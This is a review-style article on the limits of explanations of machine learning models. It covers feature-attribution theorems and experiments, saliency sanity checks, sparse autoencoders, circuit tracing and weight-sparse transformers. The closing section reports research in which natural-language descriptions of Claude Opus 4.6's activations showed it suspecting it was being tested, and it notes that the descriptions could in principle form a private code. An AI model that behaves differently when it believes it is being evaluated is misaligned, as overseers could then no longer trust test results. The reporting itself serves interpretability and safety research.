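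The small loss is not very surprising because, as in the ellipse experiment, a sum can capture much of an interaction unless the interaction reverses the direction of a feature's effect. LIME's first sum for the admissions model is off by exactly one point for every applicant, yet it captures 91 percent of the variation in scores if all four combinations of grades and test are equally common. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best sum of this kind.

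### Why images and text may be different

All 13 data sets are tables with between 5 and 57 features each, on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, wine quality and spam. Even the spam emails had already been converted to rows of numbers. Only the eight tables with yes-or-no outcomes can have an AUC. Selbæk and Hammer excluded tables made up mostly of yes-or-no columns, because methods that draw curves can't be told apart on them. They also dropped one data set on which partial dependence had failed badly for one model. On the remaining tables with yes-or-no outcomes, a plain weighted sum reached an AUC of 0.883, so interactions had little to add.

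A curve for one pixel would mean very little, because a pixel's brightness has no fixed meaning. Words have more stable meanings, but they interact. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word its own number assign positive values to both "never" and "fails", so a reader might conclude that the model treats "fails" as praise. But when the researchers hid "never", the model's prediction changed from positive to negative, which shows that the positive effect comes from the two words together.

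Kang and colleagues fit a surrogate that includes such combinations. Unlike Selbæk and Hammer, they test it by hiding random parts of a text and measuring how well the surrogate predicts the model's output for what is left. On long texts, the surrogate predicted the outputs of language models up to 20 percent better than one-word attributions did.

In *ProxySPEX*, a faster version of the method, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found an advantage of about 15 to 25 percent on film reviews, two sets of reading questions and captioned photographs. As they ran the models on more altered copies, a plain weighted sum of the parts stopped improving while the surrogate with combinations kept improving, so the sum's errors were not just due to a lack of data. They also report that SHAP had an R² below zero in the earlier tests, which is worse than always predicting the average output. The test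 puts SHAP at a disadvantage because its values have to add up correctly for the complete text, while the test texts are missing about half of their parts. Even so, the result is far below the 0.798 that SHAP reached on tables.

Including combinations of features makes an explanation more faithful but longer. For film reviews and captioned photographs, Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms per case to match the fidelity of their full surrogate. An applicant could check ten words against her essay, but she would struggle to understand 200 terms, many of them combinations of several words.

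## What feature attribution cannot tell

Suppose a second admissions model adds 4 points for good grades and 5 for a good test, with no bonus for having both. If the baseline is an applicant with neither, an applicant with both gets attributions of 4 and 5 from this model, the same as from the model with the bonus, even though the two models score other applicants differently.

| Applicant | Score with the bonus | Score from simple addition |
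|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Good grades only | 2 | 4 |
| Good test only | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 9 | 9 |

If the good test result turned out to be a clerical error, the applicant's score would fall to 2 under the first model and to 4 under the second. With a cut-off of 3.5, she would still be admitted only under the second. Her attributions are the same for both models, so they can't show whether correcting the error would change the decision.

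A different baseline distinguishes these two models, but it doesn't distinguish every pair. Measured against the average applicant, her SHAP values are 2.5 and 3 under the model with the bonus, as before, and 2 and 2.5 under the additive one. A third model, −2 + 5 × grades + 6 × test, also gives her a score of 9 and SHAP values of 2.5 and 3. However, it gives an applicant with good grades alone a score of 3, while the model with the bonus gives that applicant a 2.

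### Why attributions alone can be no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is very general. They consider a user who wants to know how a model's output changes when one feature moves by up to a small amount δ in either direction while the others stay the same. The user must choose between two possible answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls", using only the attributions.

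The theorem has three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete (its attributions add up to the output minus the baseline average) and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.
- The baseline includes cases in which the feature lies outside the small range the user is asking about.
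- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in either of the two ways inside that range and consist of two straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Let φ(f) be the attributions for a model f, and let h(φ) be the probability that the user answers "it falls" after seeing them. If F₀ contains the possible models that rise in the given way and F₁ those that fall in the given way, the user's success in the worst case is

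specificity = lowest value of 1 − h(φ(f)) over all f in F₀,

sensitivity = lowest value of h(φ(f)) over all f in F₁.

A perfect test would have a value of 1 for both. The theorem is that, for every possible h,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5.

We can see why with a model that uses only the test result. Suppose it gives 5 points for a result of 60 and 2 points for the baseline result of 20. Completeness fixes the attribution at 5 − 2 = 3, whether the score is rising or falling at 60. If a user who sees the 3 answers "it falls" with probability p, she is right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising model with probability 1 − p, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two behaviours and any attribution, there is a pair of models that behave in those two ways and both receive that attribution.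 They keep each model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and adjust its output elsewhere until the baseline average has the required value.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions usually mislead. The paper also proves an average-case result for a family of simple curves with one random coefficient. The sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the curve between 25 and 50 percent of the time.

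They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tables and three image collections. For 20 cases per data set, they asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output depended much on the feature at all. To find the true answers, they moved each feature by up to 10 percent of its range and ran the network again. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test was hard because it treated single pixels as features, and hardly anyone uses an attribution map to ask about one pixel.

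### Asking the model directly

The theorem applies only to a user who has nothing but the attributions. Anyone who can run the model can instead change the input and check the output. For the applicant with the doubtful test result, one extra run with good grades and a poor test result shows what the model would predict.

Features with many possible values take more runs. Suppose the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5 percent could ever change the output by more than 1 percent, and the output cannot change faster than the feature does. Because the output cannot jump, a change of that size would also affect a stretch of nearby values, so random checks will probably hit it. Bilodeau and colleagues give the probability of detecting it with n runs as

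1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where ε is the change in output, δ the change in the feature and L the limit on steepness. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs are enough for a 92 percent chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels that can all change at once, the researchers put it at roughly 20,000 runs.

The gradient is another exception. It is always correct for sufficiently small changes to the input because it measures their effect directly, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients also depend on the model's behavior far away at the baseline.

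The remaining way for a feature attribution to be informative is for the user to know in advance that the model is simple. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out how simple it has to be. They start with all the models a user considers possible and keep those that give the applicant her actual score. They call an explanation informative if learning it rules out at least one pattern of outputs on a random sample of other applicants. This is a low bar, and they consider it necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

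SHAP is uninformative when the model may be a decision tree of any depth. The SHAP values for one applicant depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with hers. A deep enough tree can put each of a thousand other applicants in a separate tiny leaf, give them any scores, and still produce the same SHAP values for her. SHAP becomes informative if the tree has at most K levels of questions, because it then has at most 2ᴷ leaves and cannot do this for arbitrarily many applicants.

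SHAP can fail even for a model that is a sum of one-feature curves, if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged. Explaining an applicant with a grade average of 3.62 gives the exact effect of that average but no information about the effect of 3.63. No finite number of such explanations determines the whole curve.

These proofs consider every model that the explanation does not rule out with certainty, including models whose outputs change more sharply between similar cases than those of trained models usually do. Selbæk and Hammer's SHAP curves would probably not have matched their black-box models so well if those models' outputs had changed that sharply. Günther and colleagues accept that attributions are useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. For decisions about people, they suggest giving the recipient further information with the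 explanation, such as how complex the model is.

### Rankings that change with retraining

So far the model has stayed fixed. A university that retrains its model every year may also find that the most important feature changes, even when the new model is just as accurate. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no method of ranking features can avoid this without giving something up. They define three properties:

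- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.)

Suppose two features, such as grade average and class rank, measure nearly the same thing. One training run produces a model with a larger attribution for grades, and another produces a model with a larger attribution for rank. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking puts the same one first for both models. Such a ranking is unfaithful to the second model if grades come first, and to the first model if rank does.

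The proof assumes only that both models exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that they will if the two features are interchangeable in the data, the training procedure has a random element and nothing in it favours one feature. Correlation alone is not enough. On a set of real loans, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but one feature in each pair was clearly more important, so none of the pairs changed order noticeably. When the researchers removed all randomness from training, every run gave the same ranking.

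Caraker and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, to verify 305 theorems and lemmas. The central proof needs no axioms beyond the existence of the two models, but the bounds on the size of the effect rest on 16 axioms. One of these is that a feature's attribution is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it, which was only roughly true in their own data. Lean verifies that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but not that real models satisfy them.

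Their main example uses measurements of breast tumours from 569 patients. They trained 50 boosted-tree models with different random seeds and computed the average size of each feature's SHAP values. Two features, the largest perimeter and the largest area, had a correlation of 0.98. The pair's flip rate, or how often retraining reversed their order of importance, was 48 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but differed in importance, and its flip rate was 2 percent.

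Part of the instability came from the design, because each model also used its own split of the patients into training and test sets. When all models used the same split, the share of feature pairs with a flip rate above 10 percent fell from 37 to 23 percent.

The researchers also trained 20 models on each of 77 public data sets. In 68 percent of the data sets, at least one pair of correlated features had a flip rate above 10 percent. That threshold is easy to reach in a data set with many features, because only one of its many pairs has to exceed it. The share was 35 percent for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for the rest. These figures also include reversals between features of almost equal importance, which may not matter to anyone.

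Differences in attribution between models can matter when the law requires a lender to state its main reason for refusing a loan. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, researchers trained 25 models on 10,000 loan applications. For 43 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on which model was used.

### What averaging over models costs

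Caraker and colleagues propose training many models and averaging their attributions. If M models differ only by chance, the variance of the average is 1/M of a single model's. In the loan simulation, averaging made the main reason stable for every applicant, although different kinds of income tied for 12 percent of applicants. On artificial data, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent.

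The number of models needed depends on how close the two features are. To bring the flip rate down to 5 percent takes about

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

models, where Δ is the average difference between the two features' attributions and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the perimeter and area of the tumours, Δ is only about 0.15σ, so it takes about 120. With 25 models, the flip rate for that pair was still 30 percent. The paper reports a rate of zero for 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so there was just one such average and nothing to compare it with.

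Besides taking computing time, averaging has two drawbacks. Truly interchangeable features should tie, so the ranking is no longer complete. The result is also less specific, although reporting "income, in several forms" may well be more honest than choosing between salary and bonus.

The other drawback is that the average describes what models trained in this way tend to do, while the applicant's refusal came from one particular model. That model may have relied almost entirely on her bonus. Unlike the average, its own attributions are faithful to it, and they don't change as long as the university or lender keeps using it. Caraker and colleagues therefore recommend that someone debugging a model in use look at its own SHAP values, together with a warning about which rankings are unstable.

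### Maps that barely change when the network does

Image attributions usually appear as a saliency map, a picture in which brighter pixels have larger attributions. A map that outlines the bird in a photograph looks convincing, even though a program that only detects edges would produce a similar outline.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and compared the maps before and after. They randomised either the whole network, at once or layer by layer, or just a single layer. For a weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. A method whose maps hardly change can't be describing what the network has learned.

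A second test compares a network trained on the correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels. The maps should again differ. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps did not depend on the weights or the training data. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

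*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later narrowed the result, finding that all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified, including integrated gradients, did respond to random weights. But it tested integrated gradients without the final step, multiplying by each pixel's difference from the baseline. That difference doesn't depend on the weights, so the full method's output can still show some of the picture's outline even when the network is random.

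*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions the test itself. When a picture contains only one object, a correct map and an edge detector may highlight much the same pixels, so the researchers used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and both gave clearly different maps for a random network. The researchers agree that nobody should use a method that ignores the model, but they see no reason in these tests to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation.

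Researchers still use the test on newer kinds of network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a transformer designed to show how much each patch of an image contributes, and the maps changed greatly when the weights were random. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the network, but not that the map is right, as Clark and colleagues' useless watermark illustrates.

### When methods disagree about the same case

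The applicant's good grades have received attributions of 4, 2.5, 0 and 6 for the same score from the model with the bonus, depending on the method and baseline.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that leading methods often disagree in this way on real data, across different models and types of data. A later survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), reports that the rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction in that study was typically below 0.5, for six methods and four tasks. Of the practitioners Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 84 percent had encountered this problem in their daily work. In an online study, 86 percent of responses showed that practitioners either resolved disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

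Defenders of attribution reply that the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually makes no sense until one has defined what it means for a feature to be absent and chosen what to compare the case with. On this view, all four numbers for the applicant's grades are correct. The 6 is what she would lose if her grades were poor, and the 0 is right because the applicant she is compared with has the same grades. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) similarly points out that SHAP explains a prediction relative to a background of other cases, not the effect of changing one case into another.

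Some apparent failures of feature attribution result from a badly chosen baseline. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traces part of the disagreement between attribution methods to this choice and notes that a relevant feature can become irrelevant under another baseline. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with each feature at its minimum, though both were often close to guessing. They add that a user cannot know the right baseline in advance without knowing a good deal about the data and the model.

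Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who publishes attributions report such choices, and they offer a ten-item checklist. This would help researchers, who can choose the method that fits their question, more than it would help an applicant. She wants to know what to change, and she can't learn that from a statement that her grades contributed 2.5 points relative to the average applicant, however carefully the university documents the baseline.

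Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control, during training, how much the methods disagree. But agreement is only partly reassuring. For the model with the bonus, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give 4 and 5, and neither reveals that there is a bonus.

### Do attributions help people predict a model?

An explanation that fails all these tests might still give people a useful sense of how a model behaves. Researchers check this by asking people to predict the model's outputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes a design by Hase and Bansal in which participants predict first without explanations and then with them. The improvement in their predictions measures how much the explanations helped.

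The task can take two forms, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls forward and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, a person sees a case with its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output, and predicts what it would be for an altered version of the case. The two admissions models differ only on the second task. Someone who sees attributions of 4 and 5 would naturally predict a score of 4 for an applicant with good grades alone, which is right for the additive model but twice the true score for the model with the bonus.

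*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested the first task with models that classify time series, such as a curve of measurements. Participants saw a heatmap marking the part of the curve that supposedly determined the model's answer. The researchers made some heatmaps less correct by shifting the marked part away from the part that mattered. When the heatmaps were 70 or 55 percent correct, participants predicted the model's answers hardly better than chance. But more correct heatmaps did not always lead to better predictions, so a method that scores higher on technical tests may not help people more.

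The study can't show whether the poor heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place. It also used artificial heatmaps with one kind of error, and real attributions may be noisier or wrong in other ways.

Attributions also seem to be less helpful than a model's own written reasoning, at least for language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cites two studies by Hong and Roth that compared such reasoning with attributions put into sentences. The written reasoning was substantially more helpful for predicting how the model would answer altered questions. Such studies often use another language model in place of a person, because human participants are slow and expensive. But the paper warns that these stand-ins can bypass the explanation. If they can work out the answer from the question alone, their success is weak evidence that the explanation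 would help a person.

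## How complete an account of a large model can be

An attribution reduces a model's behaviour on one case to a few numbers, so it has to leave things out. A longer account in words, formulas or code could include more, but an account that included everything might have to be as long as the model. Rao (2025) studies this question in *The Limits of AI Explainability* using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function.

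### Why a shorter explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rao treats an explanation as a function g that imitates the model f and is simple enough for a person to understand. K(f) and K(g) are the lengths, in bits, of the shortest programs that compute f and g. The central theorem is that g and f give different outputs on at least one input whenever K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant. This follows because, if g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

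The theorem compares the explanation with the shortest program for the model, not with the model's weights, so a large network can still have a short and complete explanation. Nobody has a general way to find that program, so the theorem doesn't give the length of a complete explanation for a particular network.

It also does not show that the errors matter. Suppose a model takes 30 yes-or-no features, which allow about a billion files, and follows a three-line rule except on 1,000 files scattered at random. Listing the exceptions adds more than 21,000 bits to the model's shortest program, so the three-line rule is far shorter than a complete explanation. Yet if all files are equally likely, the rule is wrong on only about one file in a million.

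Rao claims that the average error of a shorter explanation must also be above zero. This is true if the number of possible inputs is finite and all of them can occur, but it fails when some have zero probability. Suppose a model admits everybody with a grade average above 3.5, but its answers follow no pattern on files with a birth year in the future. No such file will arrive, so the one-line rule has an average error of zero, however long the shortest program for the whole model is. The proof depends on being able to rebuild the full model by adding a short list of corrections for the impossible files to the one-line rule, but that list can be very long.

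Nearly all the possible inputs to an image classifier that takes 150,528 numbers look like static, and no camera will ever produce them. A complete explanation of the classifier would have to include its outputs for all of these, though hardly anyone needs to know them.

Random functions are the hardest to explain because they have no pattern to describe. Rao's proof shows that, for a typical random yes-or-no function, any explanation up to about 18 percent of the length of the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is a severe limit. Rao claims that it holds for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but that is too strong, because an explanation that stores three-quarters of the table and answers "yes" to everything else is wrong on only about an eighth of inputs. A trained model that predicts well on new cases is not a random function, because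 it must have learned some pattern.

A short program can also be impossible to learn from. Rao equates the length of the shortest program with the mental effort needed to understand a function, but perfect chess play is a counterexample. A program for it needs only the rules of the game and an instruction to try every continuation to the end. A person could read the whole program without learning why any particular move is good. Similarly, the shortest program that reproduces a network trained on chess games against itself is at most as long as the training code with its random seed, but reading that code would not explain the network's moves.

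Rao concludes that no regulation can demand unrestricted capability, understandable explanations and negligible error at once. This conclusion also requires the premise that the most capable models have no short program that is right about the cases people care about. Feldman's rare exceptions are a reason to expect this premise to hold for image recognition, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

### Explaining only the cases nearby

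An explanation of one decision has to be right about far fewer cases than an explanation of the whole model. A decision tree with ten levels of questions and 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 questions, but an applicant's path through it has only ten. That path fully explains her result and the result of everyone else who reaches the same leaf.

Rao tries to show that a similar saving is possible for any smooth model, meaning one whose output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. One can explain the whole model to within an error of δ by dividing the space of inputs into small cells and storing one answer per cell. The number of cells grows roughly as (L/δ)ᵈ, where d is the number of features. If L/δ is 10, two features need about a hundred cells and ten features need about ten billion. Rao claims that a program of about log(Lr/δ) bits, which hardly grows at all, is enough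 to explain the model within a distance r of one case.

The proof works only if the neighbourhood is small enough for one constant answer to fit all of it. Suppose a rating changes by at most 2 points per grade point and the tolerance is 0.1. The neighbourhood then extends 0.05 grade points in each direction. The explanation is that applicants with almost the same grades get almost the same rating, which doesn't explain why they get that rating. Rao's program for larger neighbourhoods finds the right cell and returns its answer, but Rao doesn't count the bits needed to store the answers.

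The figure for the whole model is also only an upper limit. For example, a weighted sum of 100 features is smooth, but about 100 numbers describe it completely. This contradicts Rao's claim that a matching lower limit holds for every smooth model. So local explanations can be much shorter than global ones, as they are for the tree, but how much shorter depends on the model.

### Simplified copies that fail on new data

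Inputs that never occur in one data set may be common in another, so an explanation that makes no errors on the first can be wrong on the second. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on tasks such as completing code and predicting sequences of balanced brackets. They simplified the trained networks with standard tools, for example by keeping only the main directions of variation in the internal activity, and compared each simplified network with its original.

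The simplified networks matched the originals closely on data like the training data, but less closely on new kinds of data, such as brackets nested more deeply than in training. Sometimes the simplified network failed on new data that the original handled correctly. In other cases the simplified network did better, so a researcher who studied only that network would have thought the original had learned a cleaner rule than it had.

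### How much of a network's activity the features preserve

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe the computation inside a network instead of only imitating its outputs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

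An obvious place to start is with individual neurons, the units that each compute one number from their inputs. Researchers moved away from this approach because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Sparse autoencoders were meant to solve this by rewriting the activity of many neurons as a few active features.

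To measure how much the features leave out, researchers put the rebuilt activity back into the model:

1. Run the language model on ordinary text and record its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual next word.
2. Run it again, but at one layer replace the activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction.
3. Run it a third time with the activity at that layer deleted.

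The share of the loss recovered is

(L_deleted − L_rebuilt) / (L_deleted − L_original).

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 when a reconstruction replaces one layer's activity, and 7.0 when that activity is deleted. The reconstruction then recovers 4.8/5, or 96 percent, of the lost performance. This measure is lenient, because deleting a whole layer's activity ruins a model and almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, used a stricter standard, which was the amount of computing power needed to train a model to the same loss. With an autoencoder of 16 million features, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

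A list of active features also doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. For that, researchers look for circuits, small parts of a network that each carry out one identifiable behaviour. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced part of every layer in a language model with a network of sparse features trained to do the same job. They then traced the model's answer to a single prompt:

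1. Run the prompt, and record which features are active and how far the replacement misses the original activity at each layer.
2. Hold fixed these errors and the model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier word. Each feature then affects later ones through simple multiplication and addition.
3. Work backwards from the answer and keep only the strongest connections.
4. Suppress some of the features in the original model, and check that its answer changes as the diagram predicts.

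When the researchers ran the replacement without correcting its errors, it predicted the same next word as the original for about half of the prompts. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports that the diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that even those diagrams showed only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the method holds attention fixed, the diagrams don't explain why the model drew on some words rather than others.

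### A return to single neurons

Some researchers now think neurons are readable enough without such replacements. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons looked incoherent mainly because of flaws in early networks and weak tools for studying them. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of the neurons' strong responses had one main job, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the new figures depend on how much weak activity one includes and how one defines a single job.

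In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, tested how well short descriptions predict the activity of neurons in a related model. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activity on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is an easy test, since a rough description such as "Colorado" would rule out most random text. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activity with values predicted from its description. This undid 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

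Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output rather than what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 percent of the time. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these neurons represent related concepts.

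These results suggest that people can read most parts of a language model, but not that they can read all of it. One 15-word sentence for each of a million neurons would fill about 150 books, without describing any of the connections. People could look up a particular neuron in such an account, as they would in an encyclopedia. But if one answer depends on hundreds of neurons, even the explanation of that answer could be too long to follow.

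### Training a network to have few connections

A different approach is to build a language model that is easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

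The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it alone, with every other part of the model frozen at its average activity. A circuit usually had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the correct answer a probability of about 86 percent. Circuits in the sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit and leaving everything else in place severely damaged performance, so the models did use these circuits.

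The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which copies information between words, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to choose the matching closing mark. But the circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so these nine connections explain how the model closes quotations but not everything the components do.

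A circuit for closing nested lists shows that such an explanation can predict behaviour nobody had looked for. To determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, so the model would close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. By contrast, the simplified networks in Friedman and colleagues' study became less reliable in unfamiliar cases.

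Capability and interpretability clearly conflicted in this experiment, unlike in most of the comparisons on tabular data. With the total number of weights fixed, forcing more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the conflict less severe. Both capability and interpretability improved, because training had more possible connections to choose from.

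However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Phi-3-mini, the language model that runs on a phone, has 3.8 billion weights. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, partly because training has to calculate an update for every weight, including the 999 in 1,000 that end up as zero. Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the leading models.

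Circuit size is only an indirect measure of understanding, so the researchers also worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose these three because they looked simple. To apply the method to an existing model, they trained a sparse network alongside it, with extra layers that translate activity between the two, but these results are preliminary.

Few of the remaining weights have a simple description. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and found the words where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs describing when that weight matters, for example after a quotation mark, and the researchers kept the best.

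To test a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10. If restoring it in the described places lowers the loss to 2.02, the description accounts for 80 percent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.09, those other places account for 10 percent. A description passes if it applies to no more than half of the text and accounts for at least 75 percent of the effect, and the other places account for at most 25 percent.

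The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights whose description passed. For the last column, the average score on ten new text samples had to pass reliably.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary, short stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
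| Ordinary, general text | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Sparse training clearly helped, but 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the best model still had no reliable description. In the last row, 12 percent of weights passed on the original text but almost none passed on new text, which shows how easily a description can fit by accident. Even a reliable description specifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

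### From complete accounts to useful ones

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these work together, but that has proved difficult. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety within 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

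This change of priorities is fairly strong evidence that complete explanations of leading models are not close, because the people who gave up the goal had spent years on it with full access to the models. It doesn't prove that complete explanations are impossible, and Cammarata is more optimistic about them than ever.

### Translating activity into text

One method that Lindsey considers promising translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives the list of numbers that the model computes at a certain layer for one word, and writes a description of up to about 500 words or word pieces. The second estimates the numbers from that description alone. The researchers trained both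 copies to minimise the reconstruction error, as in a sparse autoencoder, but with text in place of a list of features.

After training, the descriptions preserved 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activity. The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in their ordinary meaning rather than in a private code, which the two copies could in principle have developed.

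The method helped explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a message in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. Few people would have thought to check for this. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies.

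Researchers can also edit a description and turn it back into activity. Just before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the description of its activity mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse and adjusted the model's activity to match. The model then ended the line differently about half the time, most often with "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the description captured something the model used, but a complete description should have worked more often.

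The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentions. Statements were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. A reader can check such statements against the text, but nobody can directly check claims that the model suspects or intends something.

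Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested such statements indirectly. They searched descriptions from 50 words in each response for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in 4 percent of ordinary coding sessions, and in more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 test sets. They became more frequent when the researchers strengthened the model's internal signal for being tested, and usually less frequent when they made the tests more realistic. So the descriptions change with the model's suspicion, but the percentages don't measure its strength. On one test, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, partly because 50 words are a small sample of a long response.

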